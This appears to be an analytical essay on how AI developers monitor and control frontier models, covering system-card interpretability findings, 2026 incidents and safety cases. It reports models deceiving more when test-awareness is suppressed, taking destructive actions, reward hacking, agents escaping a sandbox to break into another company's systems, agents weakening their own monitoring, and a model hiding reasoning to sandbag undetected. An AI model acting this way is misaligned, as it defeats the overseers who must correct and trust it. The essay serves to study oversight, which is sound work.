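NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised* reports that OpenAI doesn't use the probes on its largest reinforcement learning runs (training by reward) or on employees' use of Codex, its coding agent, because of the probes' sensitivity. The language model reviews this activity directly. In August, OpenAI had named frontier training runs and internal use of frontier models as its highest-risk activities, so its monitoring of these activities depends on what a model writes and does.

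### Internal analysis in system cards

A system card describes a developer's tests and safeguards for a model. In its February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported trying out attribution graphs, sparse autoencoder features and activation oracles (models that answer questions about another model's activations) as "practical tools" for assessing alignment.

Two months later, Anthropic ran an automated search through Claude Mythos Preview's training transcripts for places where a feature was unusually active, according to *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of that model's card. The search found episodes of strategic manipulation and of bypassing security. In one example, the model proposed emptying some files instead of deleting them while a feature that researchers had labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active. The label describes the kind of text that activates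 the feature, so it isn't evidence that the model felt guilty.

When researchers suppressed the internal representation of being tested in Claude Opus 4.7, a model Anthropic has released, it behaved more deceptively. The effect was larger than in recent earlier models, according to a passage quoted in *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card*. This suggests that some of the model's good behaviour in tests depended on recognising them, which would have been hard to discover from behavioural tests alone. But this kind of steering can also damage a model in ways unrelated to the chosen concept, so some of the extra deception may be a side effect.

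In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and that internal analysis indicated the model was aware these actions were transgressive. Explaining a rule more clearly won't help much if the model already represents its action as breaking the rule.

None of these findings is publicly known to have stopped a release. *Claude Opus 4.8* reports that Anthropic, assessing that later model, still judged the risk from misalignment "very low", though higher than before Mythos Preview. Internal analysis has more clearly influenced repairs, such as the correction of Opus 4.6's stray answers in Russian.

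### Failures and their reported causes

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, within days of releasing it because the model had become sycophantic. OpenAI attributed this to a reward it had added in training, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it said had weakened the reward that kept sycophancy in check. Some testers had found the model slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy that could block a release, and its other results looked good. OpenAI fixed the problem by restoring the previous version. This required no knowledge of the network's internals, but it did depend on people being able to see the problem and the company being able to undo the change.

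OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar cycle inside the company. Employees were trying out a model trained for long tasks when it failed in ways that existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, used the failures to build new tests, changed the training and monitoring, and then restored limited access.

In the most serious incident, in July 2026, agents running on an OpenAI research model left their sandbox during an internal cybersecurity test and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Diario TI reports that containment was weak and that OpenAI had not switched on its monitors for misaligned behaviour in those tests. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) also points to a problem with the training signal. It interprets the break-in as the agents finding out how to cheat on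 the test, an extreme case of reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing what the developers intended.

Goodfire says it has found a clear internal signal of reward hacking and built probes that detect it. The company sells interpretability tools, so it has a financial interest in this result. Nobody has shown that its probes would have stopped the July agents.

On 20 September a model in training got limited access to the internet despite OpenAI's new isolation measures. Containment had failed again, but this time the monitors raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. The Chinese news site IT Home (IT之家) reports in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* that OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. OpenAI also built a control that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

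Later that month OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI has since said that it holds back models like this one when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. Neither account identifies a cause in the network or its training. Behavioural tests were enough to justify the decision. In November OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

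A lack of understanding is the stated problem in only one case, from October. Two OpenAI agents weakened the monitoring of their own behaviour during ordinary programming work, and SMARTmania's *Agent OpenAI vyhodil z kódu bezpečnostní monitoring* reports that the company did not yet know why.

This count probably understates how much missing understanding matters. Engineers can find a gap in a sandbox by examining computers that people designed. They have no comparable way to find out why a network tried to get through it, so an investigation is more likely to attribute the failure to the sandbox. The sycophantic update also shows the limits of recipe understanding, since OpenAI knew exactly which reward it had added but didn't foresee the result.

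### Written reasoning that is harder to monitor

Current language models usually write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Developers can check it for signs of bad intentions without studying the model's activations, but this works only if the model writes down the reasoning that leads to its answer or action.

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it reported a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors could use the model's written reasoning (The Stack, *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*). According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra can control this reasoning better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly in tests and carry out some sabotage tasks without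 being detected.

Most of this evidence comes from tests in which people instructed the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI also found no sign of messages hidden in innocent-looking text, and took this to mean that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. Results on its standard evaluations also declined, according to a system card passage quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*.

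OpenAI says Astra nevertheless behaves better than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. But if the system that raises the flags relies partly on the written reasoning, a model that reveals less in it will receive fewer flags even if it behaves no better.

In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra evades monitoring of its reasoning better than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in some tests, and shows more signs of detecting when it is being tested. He expects that such monitoring will soon have little value in the cases that matter most, although monitors with access to both reasoning and actions can still catch some attempts at evasion.

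Changes in model design could make written reasoning even less informative. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) discusses looped transformers, which run their activations through the same layers several times so they can do more computation before writing the next word. The safety experts in the article worried less about Astra than about other companies extending the technique until models reasoned in a form nobody could read. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard.

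OpenAI concluded that developers need ways to audit a model that go beyond its chain of thought. Its leaders have since moved closer to the 2020 argument. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (1 December 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities far exceeded what people can understand. They propose limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, which developers could cross only after demonstrating adequate safeguards. The criteria for the first limit would focus on whether people can still monitor the models.

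Unlike meanderingmoose, Altman and Brockman treat the gap in understanding as something developers can manage by limiting the system. Their preferred measure is perplexity, which tracks how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning, so a much more capable model could stay under a limit based on perplexity alone. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits.

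### What a safety case would have to establish

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can soon be as rigorous as those in aviation, because of "the emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability".

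OpenAI's proposed guidelines cover training, containment and monitoring. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that developers would check training data for tasks that reward cheating, track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and block further training past set thresholds. The automated graders would not see a model's written reasoning, so that training doesn't teach the model to hide it. Several senior managers would review each case, and IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds that each should have a veto.

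Much of a safety case can be made without understanding the model's internal mechanisms. Engineers can test a sandbox by having strong models attack it. Checking whether training rewarded cheating requires understanding how the model was trained. Developers can estimate how well monitors work by replaying known misbehaviour and counting how much of it the monitors catch.

It is much harder to show that the model will behave in new situations as it did in tests. Suppose a model completes 54,000 independent test tasks without a serious failure. A standard statistical rule then gives 95% confidence that its rate of serious failures is below 3/54,000, or 1 in 18,000. But this bound applies only to tasks like those in the test, and only if the model doesn't behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

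An explanation of the mechanism could extend the guarantee to untested inputs, as it did for tiny networks that pick the largest number in a list, but no one can do this for a frontier model. For now, a safety case has to rest mainly on the argument that the model couldn't do much harm even if it tried. That argument depends on the sandbox containing the model or the monitors catching it, and it weakens as models become more capable.

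### Evidence from developers about themselves

Nearly all of this information comes from the companies that built the models. OpenAI replayed the July incident with its new monitors running, and the monitors raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents first left the sandbox. In the real incident, the agents broke into Hugging Face more than 30 hours after first leaving the sandbox. Diario TI points out that OpenAI did the reconstruction itself and has published no independent validation. OpenAI also built the monitors after the incident, so their success on this known case is weak evidence that they would catch the next one.

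Anthropic's system cards have drawn similar criticism. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* notes that most of the evaluators came from the same family of models as the one being tested, so they may agree because they share assumptions. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated* criticizes Anthropic for having Opus 4.6 help debug its own evaluation.

Outsiders are beginning to get more access. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Goodfire will analyse the models' internals. Six people from Apollo will spend four months assessing whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, including whether training encouraged this and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable. OpenAI can ask them to remove confidential information from their reports, but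 it can't ask them to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable.

When a company admits to a failure, that is fairly good evidence that the failure happened, because the company has little reason to invent one. The absence of reported failures is much weaker evidence that a system is safe. Reported incidents can also rise because monitoring has improved, and OpenAI greatly expanded its monitoring in 2026.

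These records can't show how much internal knowledge contributes to control, either. That would take an experiment with a comparison group, like the blind audits in which teams searched for a planted objective. One such experiment would compare Astra with a second Astra that OpenAI trained and used in the same way but without probes.

### If models learned while people used them

Premise 5, that a learning system's concepts constantly change, is a poor description of deployed models. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) explains that developers train a model, freeze its weights, evaluate it and then deploy it. The model learns nothing permanent from its users until the developer trains a new version. A chatbot that remembers someone's name is looking up stored text, and its weights stay the same.

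The premise that a system's learned representations keep changing fits training runs better than deployed systems. A model that uses tools during reinforcement learning acts while training is still changing its weights, and OpenAI's 20 September incident happened during such a run.

Under continual learning, the weights would also change during ordinary use. The Oxford analysis describes a hypothetical coding assistant that learns whenever a user accepts or rejects its suggestions. It could pick up new software libraries and a team's habits, but after six months it would no longer be the model the evaluators tested.

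It might also lose its safety training through catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to overwrite old knowledge as they learn something new. For example, suppose an assistant refuses a request when this score is above 1:

score = w × danger

At first w is 2. A request for malware has a danger of 0.9 and scores 1.8, while a legitimate question about testing a company's defences has a danger of 0.6 and scores 1.2. The assistant refuses both. Users complain about the second refusal, and their feedback trains the assistant to score that question 0. With a squared loss and a learning rate of 0.1, each update multiplies w by 0.928. After three updates, the assistant answers the legitimate question. After eight, it also helps with malware, although nobody gave it feedback about malware.

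Developers can counter this by mixing old examples into the new training. If the malware request should still score 1.8 and both examples count equally, the best value of w is about 1.38. The assistant then refuses the malware request, which scores 1.25, and answers the legitimate question, which scores 0.83. This works only for behaviour that the old examples cover.

Testing a continually learning model more often would help, but according to the Oxford analysis, the model could learn from the tests how to pass them. The analysis also suggests limiting how much a model may change from the version that evaluators tested. In the example, a limit of 0.5 on the change in w would preserve the model's refusal of malware requests, but a limit of 1 would not. Choosing between these limits requires knowing what w does, and a frontier model has too many weights for anyone to know this about each one.

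The analysis therefore also suggests checking after every update whether the mechanism behind refusal is still there. For example, developers could watch 50 features that implement refusal, which would take much less work than testing every possible prompt and might reveal damage before behaviour changed. The analysis, which appeared in January 2026, said that mature methods for this did not exist. Crosscoders and refitted probes now do part of this checking between saved checkpoints, but developers would still have to find the right features first and confirm after each update that the model acts on them.
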